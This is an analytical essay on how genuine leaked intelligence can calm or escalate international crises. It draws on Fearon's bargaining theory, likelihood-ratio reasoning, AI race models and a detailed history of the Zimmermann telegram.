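# Genuine leaked intelligence and the escalation of international crises in a world with AI

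## What genuine leaked intelligence is, and how it differs from a forgery

Intelligence is information that a state gathers and processes to alert its leaders to threats and opportunities. Much of it concerns what other states can do and intend to do. Nilsson (2025) uses the word in this sense in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a report for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga. Governments guard such information closely, along with their own plans and deliberations, but some of it occasionally gets out. When the material is real and gets out while two states are close to fighting, it can change what they do next. A German telegram that Britain intercepted in 1917 helped draw the United States into the First World War. Aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, which the United States showed at the United Nations in 1962, helped President Kennedy negotiate the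 missiles' removal.

### Crisis, escalation, intention

A state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time for response and a high probability of military hostilities. This definition comes from *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007), a dataset that many scholars of crises use. Because the definition depends on what leaders perceive, a document can start a crisis before any soldier has moved. For example, a president might read an opposing army's orders and come to believe that only ten days remain to respond.

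Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation, such as from words to alerts to force. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, adds that the rise must cross a line that at least one participant considers significant. One side may not see a line that the other considers vital, so a state can escalate inadvertently by deliberately doing something it thinks is harmless. RAND distinguishes this from deliberate escalation, which a state chooses for advantage or as a signal, and from accidents, such as bombing the wrong target. Publishing an opponent's secret plan may well be inadvertent escalation, because the publisher may intend it as a warning while the exposed government may see it as preparation for an attack. *Back to the Brink*, by the Dutch think-tank HCSS, points out that escalation can also spread to new places and domains.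 Escalation also tends to lead to more escalation, because once a crisis has begun neither side wants to lose, however small the original stakes.

A state's capability is what it is able to do, and satellites can photograph much of it. Its intention is what its government has decided or is inclined to do, which outsiders have to infer. Speeches are poor evidence of intention because leaders posture and bluff. An essay in War on the Rocks describes how intelligence analysts struggle to decide how much weight to give speeches relative to military strength and past behaviour. A secret paper seems to avoid this problem because the people who wrote it were addressing each other and had no foreign audience to impress.

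Leaders may also believe such a document more readily than they should. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), compared how American and British leaders and their intelligence services judged the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. The services relied on the military inventories they had spent years counting. Leaders gave more weight to vivid evidence, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side, and were reluctant to rely on dry material such as doctrinal manuals. A stolen transcript of a rival president's private remarks is also very vivid evidence.

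Yarhi-Milo also sorts intentions into three kinds. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power, and status quo states want to keep what they have. Opportunistic states would welcome a change in their favour but will not sacrifice much for it, and they may keep plans ready in case an easy chance appears. A contingency plan, which a government may never order carried out, is therefore weak evidence of intention. Before the Second World War, according to HistoryNet, the US War Department even had a plan for hostilities with Britain, called War Plan Red. Nobody could sensibly have inferred from it that President Roosevelt meant to attack the British.

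### Who releases the secret, and who receives it

A secret can reach outsiders in three ways. In one, a spy's report or an intercepted message goes to a single foreign government and stays there. Neither the secret's owner nor the public knows this has happened, and the government that holds the secret can adjust its policy quietly.

In a deliberate disclosure, a government chooses to publish what it has learned about an adversary. It decides the timing and wording, and it is accountable for the result. Riemer argues in *Official Public Intelligence Disclosure as a Tool of Foreign Policy* that, before outright war, such a disclosure can help a state deter or compel an opponent, or win legitimacy for a policy. States sometimes collect intelligence specifically for this use, according to *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*.

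A leak is a release that the owner of the material did not authorise, whether by an insider, a hacker or a foreign service. No government publicly explains it. A leak can be a single email or thousands of pages. In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked one email. Global Voices' *The leaks we missed* (2025) recounts that in this email the American National Security Agency asked for help in spying on the UN offices of six countries whose votes might decide whether the Security Council backed an invasion of Iraq.

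The line between a leak and a disclosure is less clear than the definitions suggest. Nilsson notes that governments have long passed intelligence to the press through authorised "leaks", which are really disclosures they don't publicly acknowledge. When a foreign service sends stolen files to a newspaper and hides its role, a government has decided to release them, but readers cannot tell which government or why.

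The table sorts cases by who releases the material and who receives it. "The rival" is the state in direct confrontation with the secret's owner, and "a third state" is one outside that confrontation.

| Who releases it | One leader | A circle of officials | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | – | Britain shares its evidence about the poisoning of Sergei Skripal with allies, 2018 | The United States shows photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 |
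| A third state | Britain gives President Wilson's government the Zimmermann telegram, 1917 | Turkey shares a transcript of Jamal Khashoggi's killing with other intelligence services, 2018 | The United States and Britain publish Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, 2021–22 |
| An insider | – | A spy copies ministry files for a foreign service | The *Chicago Tribune* prints a secret American war estimate, 1941 |
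| A hacker | – | Hackers copy files that only their own state's analysts read | Russian military intelligence steals Democratic Party emails, which then appear online, 2016 |

Insiders and hackers seldom have direct access to a president, so their cells in the first column are empty. The 2016 emails are an awkward fit because, although they were real and the theft was political, they concerned an election campaign and contained no plan for war. The Skripal and Khashoggi material concerned attacks that had already happened.

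Secrets also move from one audience to another, nearly always towards the public, so a government that shares one with a few allies cannot count on it staying secret. Wilson had the Zimmermann telegram for only a few days before the newspapers printed it. Riemer and Sobelman, who study disclosure as a means of coercion, describe a similar leak, of the Khashoggi transcript. Turkish intelligence had prepared a translation and shared it with other services, and in December 2018 CNN published parts of it from a source who was not Turkish.

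### What "genuine" means

People who call a leaked document genuine may mean that it is authentic, that its content is accurate, or that it reflects a decision rather than a draft or one option among several. A document is authentic if the office named on it produced it on the date it bears and nobody has altered it since.

Archivists have worked on the difference between authenticity and accuracy for centuries, in a discipline called diplomatics, the critical study of documents. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, gives the example of a birth certificate on which a clerk has accidentally entered the wrong date. The certificate is genuine because the proper office issued it in the proper form, but it is inaccurate. Medieval landowners who lost a charter in a fire sometimes forged a replacement with the same contents, so the document was counterfeit even though what it stated was true. Kastenhofer,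 in *The logic of archival authenticity* (2015), states that a record is authentic when it is what it claims to be, whether or not its content is true.

Accuracy becomes a pressing worry when a leaked document comes from one state and describes another's secrets. In October 2024 two highly classified American documents about Israel's preparations for a strike on Iran appeared online. They recorded only what American agencies had seen or concluded, and their markings pointed to satellite images, but some coverage called them Israel's "plans", as International Intrigue's *Who just leaked US intelligence on Israel?* noted. The diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 similarly contained American diplomats' accounts of what Arab leaders had said, including the calls for a strike on Iran reported in Space War's *WikiLeaks unleashes a flood of damaging US cables* (2010).

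It is harder to establish that a document reflects a decision than that it is authentic or accurate, as an invented case shows. The defence staff of a country called Arvenia writes a paper headed "Seizure of the Strait Islands". The letterhead is right, a real colonel has signed it, and its figure for landing craft is correct. In March the defence minister receives it with two other papers, one proposing inspections of shipping and the other no action. The minister chooses inspections. In October Arvenia quarrels with its neighbour Belmark over the strait, and somebody sends the islands paper to a Belmark newspaper without the other two papers or the minister's note.

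The leaked paper would pass any forensic examination. Arvenian officers wrote it, and its figures are correct. But a Belmark reader who takes it as a statement of what Arvenia is about to do has been badly misled, and Arvenia will find the mistake hard to correct. It cannot call the paper a fake. It can truthfully say that the minister considered the option and rejected it, but a government that had chosen the option would say the same.

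The likelihood ratio gives a rough measure of how much the paper should worry Belmark's leaders. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To use made-up numbers, suppose that a government bent on seizing the islands would have such a paper on file 95 times in 100, and that a government with no such intention would have one 80 times in 100, because military staffs routinely draw up plans. The ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.2, so leaders who had put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent should now put it just under 12. Suppose instead that the newspaper had printed a signed order with a date, and that Belmark could expect to see such an order in half of all cases of real intention and in one case in 200 without it. The ratio would be 100, and the same 10 per cent would become about 92. The order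 would be much stronger evidence of an attack than the paper, even though both documents are equally authentic.

The missing papers make things worse. Somebody chose to send only one of three options, so Belmark sees this document because it is alarming, not because it is typical of Arvenian thinking.

Drafts still have value. Duranti defines a draft as a provisional text that its writers prepare for correction, and considers it very important to historians because it records how an intention took shape. Some documents fall between an option and a decision. On 4 December 1941 the *Chicago Tribune* ran the headline "F.D.R.'S WAR PLANS!" over extracts from a secret document. American Heritage's *The Big Leak* (2026) says the document exposed the plan for war with Germany that Roosevelt had repeatedly denied having. It was an authentic army and navy estimate, which Roosevelt had requested in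 July, of what the country would have to produce to win. HistoryNet's account distinguishes it from ordinary contingency plans such as War Plan Red because it declared that the United States must enter the war to save Britain and set a target date. That distinction seems right, and it makes the estimate much stronger evidence of intention than War Plan Red, though the estimate was not an order to fight.

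### What a forgery lacks

A forgery is presented as having an origin that it does not have. Kastenhofer distinguishes between wholly invented documents, backdated documents and real documents with an altered detail. An amateur historian changed one digit in the date on a pardon signed by Abraham Lincoln, from 1864 to 1865, which made a routine paper look like Lincoln's last official act. The US National Archives put it on display and discovered the change only in 2011. A similarly small change to the date on an old contingency plan would make it look current.

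Readers usually trust a record because of where it has been. In the ancient world, Duranti writes, a document was authentic because a temple or public archive had kept it, and some archivists still regard unbroken custody as the best protection against fakes. A leak breaks custody by definition, so a genuine leak and a competent forgery can look much alike when first published.

After a leak, a genuine document tends to survive checking better than a forgery does. The meeting it mentions is in other people's diaries, and the units it lists exist. Each check usually adds support, but never complete certainty. Scholars accepted the Donation of Constantine, a forged grant of power to the papacy, for centuries. A genuine document's author may also have to admit to it. Some Americans doubted the Zimmermann telegram until the German foreign minister confirmed at a press conference that it was real.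 The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Zimmermann Telegram and the U.S. Entry Into World War I* quotes him: "I cannot deny it. It is true."

In a crisis, the most important difference between a forged document and a genuine one is how the governments involved can end the dispute. If the document is forged, the accused government can deny it, specialists can show where the forger went wrong, and the offended government can drop the matter without conceding anything. A genuine document can't be dismissed this way, so its author has to explain the document, disown the policy or carry it out.

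Showing that a document is forged can defuse a crisis only if people are willing to accept that it is fake. In early December 2026 a transcript circulated in which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, appeared to discuss blockading Russia's sea routes and seizing Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Eyal (2026), in *A fake document alleging aggression against Russia is an ominous warning*, treats it as a forgery, but Russia kept promoting it, according to The Irish Times' *Russia pushes widely dismissed 'transcript' of French-British plot to help seize Kaliningrad* (2026). In Pakistan, an editorial in The Express Tribune, *A leaked phone call?* (2026), traced the text to a little-known Japanese outlet, yet still called the conversation merely "alleged" and described Moscow as unnerved by it. Forgers can also insert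 false pages into real files, and guilty governments can call real files fake, so genuine leaks and forgeries are harder to tell apart during a crisis than in theory.

Proving that leaked material is authentic does not resolve the political problem it creates, and scholars disagree about what governments do next. The Council on Foreign Relations essay opens with the claim that revealing secret communications can propel states to war. *Exposing Espionage*, a study of how states react when they catch each other spying, argues that they usually show restraint. They choose less risky options, use plausible deniability, or decide that the exposure does not amount to a security threat. The two claims are compatible, since catching a spy is not the same as reading an enemy's plan. But they suggest opposite answers about whether the truth calms a crisis or inflames it, and a government that holds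 a rival's real secrets, or has had its own published, needs to know under what conditions it does each.

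## How true information about an adversary can prevent a war or cause one

War destroys part of what the two sides want, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on a division close to the one they expect the fighting to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops governments from doing this. His article on bargaining doesn't discuss leaks, but its answers help explain when a true leak calms a crisis and when it escalates one.

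### Why a settlement should exist

In Fearon's example, two states, A and B, are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each state, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. More generally, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Such settlements always exist as long as war costs something.

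The result needs three assumptions. First, some true probability of victory exists, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, leaders don't enjoy gambling, so they would take half the prize for certain over an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing. Fearon argues that even when the prize seems hard to divide, like a throne or a holy city, states can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. As late as 1898, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

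Two obstacles can still prevent a deal. The first is that a state has private information about its strength, resolve or plans and a motive to lie about it. The second is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use a future advantage. A leak tends to remove the first obstacle, but it can also alert a government to the second.

### Illustration 1 (calming): a leak removes a gamble

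A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A 10, so fighting is worth 40 to A. War would cost B either 30 or 5, and only B knows which. Fighting is therefore worth 20 to a high-cost B and 45 to a low-cost B, the resolute type. A makes one offer, and B accepts if it is at least as good as fighting.

| A's offer to B | If war costs B 30 | If war costs B 5 |
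|---|---|---|
| 20 | B accepts and A keeps 80 | B fights and A can expect 40 |
| 45 | B accepts and A keeps 55 | B accepts and A keeps 55 |

A can avoid war by offering 45, which leaves it with 55. If it offers 20 instead, it keeps 80 if B's costs of war are high, but a resolute B will fight, and war is worth only 40 to A. If q is the probability that B is resolute, the low offer is worth an average of 80(1 − q) + 40q to A, which exceeds 55 whenever q is below 62.5 per cent. If A puts q at 30 per cent, for example, the low offer is worth 68, so A makes it and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war.

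Suppose B's cabinet minutes leak and show that B is resolute. A offers 45, B accepts, and A gets 55 instead of the 40 it could expect from fighting. If the minutes had shown that B had high costs of fighting, A would have offered 20 and B would have accepted that too. There is no war in either case. B may still have good reason to guard the minutes, because if its costs are high, it does much better when A wrongly thinks it is resolute and offers 45.

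B cannot solve the problem by telling A the truth, because B would claim to be resolute even if it had much to lose from a war. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary, Jagow, had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. A state can make its resolve more believable by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon points out that such signals can raise the risk of war. Leaked minutes might convince A without any mobilisation, since B's ministers wrote them for each other, but A would still have to consider whether B had leaked them on purpose.

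The leak in this example fully reveals B's costs, which real leaks seldom do. Suppose instead that A is initially 70 per cent sure that B is resolute, so it makes the safe offer and there is no risk of war. Then A obtains a true report that B's army is short of fuel, and such a report is 2.5 times as likely if B's costs are high. A's belief that B is resolute should fall to about 48 per cent, which is below the threshold, so A switches to the low offer. If B is resolute despite the fuel shortage, the true report leads to a war that the two states would otherwise have avoided.

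Leaks about military strength can also change the odds of winning. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct the Russian view because the Russians would not have believed its claims, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. If that plan had leaked, Russia might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria, but it might also have reinforced its positions and become more confident.

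### Illustration 2 (inflaming): a leak shows that time is running out

This time A and B are dividing something that yields 100 a year for four years, such as an oilfield. The winner of a war in the first year takes the income from all four. War would cost each side 10. A has an even chance of winning, so war now is worth 0.5 × 400 − 10, or 190, to A. If A expects the odds to stay even, it has no reason to fight, because an equal split every year would give it 200.

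Then a genuine document from B's defence ministry leaks. It describes a weapons programme that will cut A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2 after the first period. War now is still worth 190 to A, but war in the second period would be worth only 0.2 × 300 − 10, or 50. As in Fearon's model, B will set the terms once it is stronger, so it will need to give A only 50 over the last three periods. Even if B hands over the whole 100 in the first period, A gets at most 150 from peace, so it attacks. A would attack even if it could set the later terms itself, because peace would then give it at most 170.

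An equal split throughout would give each side 200, which both prefer to the 190 they can expect from war. B would happily promise this split, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Neither side has misunderstood anything, and more honesty would not help. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack.

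In 1914, German leaders had a similar fear about the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would be free to break that promise. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to risk war.

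With these numbers, A attacks only if the shift is large enough to push its later chance of winning below one third. If the document had shown a fall to 0.4, peace could have given A up to 210, and a deal would have been possible. B could also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to do this, and that powers that gained territory in the past sometimes let their rivals gain some too. A leak that comes early enough leaves time to negotiate such a limit.

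A leak can also reveal that whoever attacks first has an advantage, for example by showing when a rival's aircraft will sit exposed on a few airfields. If the attacker in the $100 example wins 60 per cent of the time, each side needs at least $40 to be content with peace, so the range shrinks from $30–70 to $40–60. At 70 per cent, only an even $50 split is stable, and above 70 per cent no settlement is. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, but a narrower range makes every other problem harder to solve.

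### How much a document should change a leader's mind

Most leaked documents are only evidence about what a rival will do. A document's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it would be to exist if the rival were going to attack than if it were not. To update on the document, a leader multiplies the odds of an attack by this ratio. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9. To use invented ratios, an order recalling reservists by a fixed date might have a ratio of 20, which would change the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 69 per cent. A contingency plan might have a ratio of 1.5, which would change the odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14 per cent.

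| Belief before the leak | After a contingency plan (ratio 1.5) | After strong evidence (ratio 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 10% | 14% | 69% |
| 40% | 50% | 93% |

The same document can leave one minister calm and convince another that war is coming, even if neither makes a mistake. A leak is more dangerous during a crisis because leaders already half expect an attack.

Analysts reading a large leak can make a different error, which is to count related documents as independent evidence. Five contingency plans, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 10 per cent belief to 46 per cent if they were independent. But if the same planning staff routinely writes all five, whatever its government intends, the other four add almost nothing to the first, and the belief should stay near 14 per cent.

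### Whether leaders reason this way

Yarhi-Milo provides some of the best evidence on this question, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. One aim of the study is to distinguish this kind of updating from what leaders actually do. If leaders followed the rule above, two people with the same starting belief and uncertainty would respond similarly to the same new evidence, and contrary evidence would always reduce their confidence at least a little.

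President Carter's administration did not behave like this. In early 1978, when Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia to expel the Somali army, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought the intervention was part of a wider Soviet plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were exploiting an opportunity. Carter leaned towards Vance's view, but came round to Brzezinski's when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In Yarhi-Milo's account, he did so partly because he felt personally betrayed, having believed that he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had reached an understanding when they met in Vienna that June. Vance called the invasion an aberration with mainly defensive motives, and still thought so long afterwards.

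This disagreement doesn't quite prove that anyone was irrational. Vance may have thought that a defensive Soviet Union was almost as likely to invade Afghanistan as an expansionist one, in which case the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and he learned little from the invasion. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping that a leak will settle an argument, because the ratio depends on the reader's theory of the adversary, which the document doesn't supply. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, is harder to excuse, because he did not revise his view that the Soviet Union was expansionist even after Mikhail Gorbachev had made a series of concessions that required great sacrifices.

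Intelligence agencies were more systematic, but their reasoning could be circular. American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then treated the projections as evidence of those intentions. The agencies also had trouble competing with a president's own impressions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled having to concede that the president, who had met Brezhnev, might understand him better than the analysts did.

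Yarhi-Milo's three cases all concern British or American judgements of long-term intentions, so they are only indirect evidence about how a leader would read a stolen document with days to decide. Fearon observes that leaders often revise their view of an opponent's determination, but he knew of no clear case in which an opponent's firmness made leaders lower their estimate of their own chances of winning. If that is right, a leak about an opponent's resolve is more likely to calm a crisis than a leak about its strength.

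### What a leak would do in a race to build advanced AI

In a race to build a dangerous technology, knowing more about a rival can raise the danger even if nobody considers war. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

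They solved the model for three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

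Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less to gain from cutting corners. It is also the least realistic case, since a team usually knows something about its own progress. A leak that exposes both programmes moves the teams from the middle column to the last one, which increases the danger in the first row and reduces it in the second. In the last column, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a team that learns it is ahead by 0.1 takes so few precautions that a disaster is 90 per cent likely, while a team ahead by 1 takes every precaution.

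The assumption that the highest score always wins is strong, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it in a model of a race between two states, where a state's chance of winning rises with its lead at a rate they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins about 62 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and over 99 per cent of the time when it is 10. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reached about 6, and more dangerous above that.

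Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War races. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. True information might have prevented much of that build-up. But true information sped up the space race in 1957, when the satellite Sputnik publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not use these examples to test their model, and they concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others.

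They expect decisiveness to be low while a field is new and high near the end of a race, when everyone can see what remains to be done. If so, the same leak about a rival's AI programme becomes more dangerous as the race goes on. The leak might also contain technical secrets that help the laggard catch up, as when spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. The model doesn't include spying, so it leaves this effect out. The omission may matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technologies, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up, so stolen designs could remove that restraint.

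In both race models the danger is an accident, but war is also a risk. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a state that is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk that a rival will attack first. A leaked timetable showing that such a system is a year away would put the rival in A's position in Illustration 2, though its later chances might fall even further. The rival could put little trust in a promise to use the system gently, for the same reason that A could put little trust in B's promise to keep splitting the income equally.

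Whether accurate information about a rival's AI programme reduces the risk of war depends on what it shows. Evidence that a feared rival is years behind should calm a government that was considering a crash programme or an attack. Accurate information may also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only for certain gaps between the rivals, so they would need to know roughly how large the gap is. A leak could reveal this, but an agreed inspection would do so without also giving away the designs.

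### Objections to treating a state as one rational actor

Fearon acknowledges that the theory describes unitary states led by rational people, and that real leaders may be biased, may mishandle complicated evidence, or may benefit from a war while others bear the losses. Fearon argues that nobody can tell how much irrationality or domestic politics matters without first working out what rational states would do. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the theory a safe guide to a particular crisis.

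A leak that proves B is resolute could no longer prevent the war in Illustration 1 if A's leader gained 20 politically from fighting, perhaps because publication of a secret had angered voters. War would then be worth 60 to that leader, and a resolute B would still accept no less than 45. These add up to 105, but there is only 100 to divide, so no offer would satisfy both leaders.

The assumption also leaves out disagreement within a government. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders judge the same uncertainties differently, and that what one country considers a reasonable hedge can look like aggression to another. It concludes that diplomatic communication cannot entirely remove the resulting danger of miscalculation. The race models give each team a single level of safety, but a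 leaked memo from an AI laboratory might come from a safety group that was about to lose the argument, or from a manager whose proposal the company rejected.

The Carter administration had the same problem. If Moscow had obtained one of Brzezinski's weekly reports to Carter in the spring of 1978, it would have read that the Soviet Union had a grand design in Africa and that Washington should respond firmly. Vance's memo to Carter of 29 May would instead have shown a secretary of state worried that American policy was turning too sharply. Both documents were authentic and both men meant what they wrote, but Carter had not yet settled on either view.

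## The Zimmermann telegram and the effect of a proven document on the public

On 16 January 1917 Germany's foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram to the German ambassador in Washington, Johann von Bernstorff, to pass on to the German minister in Mexico City. Zimmermann wrote that German submarines would begin unrestricted warfare on 1 February, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. Germany would still try to keep the United States neutral. If that failed and war became certain, the minister was to offer Mexico an alliance, with generous funding and German consent for it to reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He was also to suggest that Mexico's president, Venustiano Carranza, invite Japan to join.

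The telegram was a hasty contingency plan. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, Boghardt's 2012 history based on German, British and American archives, traces it to a foreign ministry official named Hans Arthur von Kemnitz. Zimmermann, who had spent the war organising covert operations against the Allies, spent "hardly any time" on the draft before signing it, according to a review in The Washington Times (2012). On 5 February, after the United States had broken off relations, he sent a second message telling the minister to start talks with Carranza "even now". American newspapers later published the first telegram. Anyone who called it a mere contingency plan described it correctly but missed that German policy had since changed.

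### How Britain hid its source

Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cables early in the war. To help peace talks, President Wilson's government let German diplomats send coded messages over the State Department's own cable, which ran through London. British intelligence routinely read American diplomatic traffic, so it found the telegram inside an American message on 17 January. Codebreakers in Room 40, the British navy's decryption unit, had a rough version by midday. Foreign Office Historians' *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017) reproduces that first text. It includes the date unrestricted submarine warfare would begin and the proposed alliance, but has many gaps and doesn't mention Texas.

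Captain William Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, ordered his staff to keep the message off the files and tell nobody. He did not inform even the Foreign Office until 5 February. Hall later said he had been afraid of alerting the Germans, but Boghardt finds this unconvincing, since the Germans were bound to wonder about a leak whenever it came. Hall's real worry was that the Americans would realise Britain was reading their messages. He also hoped that the submarine campaign alone would bring the United States into the war, so that he would never have to use the telegram.

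When Wilson only broke off relations with Germany, Hall looked for a second copy. He knew Bernstorff must have forwarded the telegram to Mexico. The German legation there did not have the new codebook, so Bernstorff would have had to use an older code, which Room 40 had largely worked out. A British diplomat obtained the forwarded version from the Mexican telegraph office. It reached Hall on 19 February, and Room 40 read all of it that day.

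Hall now had a complete text and a harmless explanation of where it came from. He showed the telegram to Edward Bell, a secretary at the American embassy, before the Foreign Office had agreed to share it. The foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, then gave his approval and on 23 February formally handed a translation to the American ambassador, Walter Hines Page. Page's cable to Washington the next day, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, said that the British had "bought" the telegram in Mexico and could read it because they had obtained a German codebook early in the war. The British had indeed bought a copy, but the cable left out the original interception, and its claim about the codebook was false because Room 40 had reconstructed the code by analysis.

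### How the Americans checked it

The British also told Washington how to find a copy for itself. The coded message would begin with the numbers 130 and 13042 and include 97556, which stood for Zimmermann's signature, near the end. Frank Polk, the acting secretary of state, put pressure on the telegraph company Western Union, and by 27 February he had the message from its files. This was good evidence, because an American company had held the copy since January and it matched the British description. But the copy was still in code, so it proved only that the German embassy had sent that sequence of numbers to Mexico, not what the numbers meant.

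Wilson's government published the telegram before its own people had decoded it. On 28 February the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, secretly gave a paraphrase to an Associated Press reporter, and newspapers across the country printed it on 1 March. The Senate asked that day whether the telegram was authentic, and Lansing answered that the government had evidence establishing that it was. Bell went to the British Admiralty to decode the Western Union copy on 2 March, the day after publication, so that the government could say it had the text from "our own people".

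The session nearly went wrong because Nigel de Grey, the codebreaker helping Bell, had brought a copy of the codebook with many entries missing. He feared Bell would suspect a trick if he fetched another, so he filled in the missing words from memory. The surviving pages begin in Bell's handwriting and end in de Grey's. De Grey later wrote that "a more unconvincing demonstration could never have been given".

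He had a point, because Bell was using a British codebook with a British guide and could not have told a real entry from an invented one. A better test would have been to decode other German messages with the same book, since an invented code would be very unlikely to produce sensible German from messages its inventor had never seen. Polk collected more of Bernstorff's telegrams, and Lansing asked Britain for the code so that Americans could read them in Washington. Britain refused and offered to decode them in London instead. The American government was right to believe the telegram, but its belief depended largely on trusting Hall.

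The published text also differed slightly from Zimmermann's. He had consented to a Mexican reconquest. Room 40 translated this as "an understanding on our part", and the Associated Press printed that "it is understood that Mexico is to reconquer" the territory. As Boghardt points out, this made Germany seem to be urging Mexico on. Lansing left out Bernstorff's part to hide the route through Washington. The Associated Press added a note, based on Lansing's briefing, which called the telegram the "missing link" in a series of rumoured German plots. Balfour, meanwhile, told Page that large numbers of Germans were arriving in Mexico every day, which his envoy there had not confirmed. The public therefore received a genuine document with a misleading account of its origin and an exaggerated account of the danger.

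### Why Zimmermann's admission mattered more than the proof

Historians disagree about how many Americans thought the telegram was a forgery. 1914-1918-online's *Zimmermann Telegram* (2014), an encyclopedia entry by Stefan Rinke, says a majority did. Guy Gaunt, the British naval attaché in New York, reported that nineteen men out of twenty thought so. Boghardt is more sceptical that disbelief was so common. He found that none of the 21 English-language newspapers in his study dismissed the telegram as fake, though all ten German-language ones expressed doubts, and that only two senators explicitly called it a forgery. Gaunt's main example was a dinner with about eighteen prominent men, mostly Republicans who favoured war. They told him the telegram was a forgery, but a few vague assurances satisfied them, so their doubts can't have been very deep.

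The question of who had supplied the telegram was more awkward for the government. In the Senate on 1 March, William Stone, a Democrat who opposed entering the war, asked whether it had come from a government fighting in Europe. Reporters had already told him that it came from Britain. Senator James O'Gorman suggested that Britain might have forged it, as belligerents had deceived the United States before. The government could not fully answer O'Gorman without confirming Stone's suspicion, because any technical proof would have led back to Room 40 and to the embarrassing fact that a friendly power had given the United States a document to draw it into a war.

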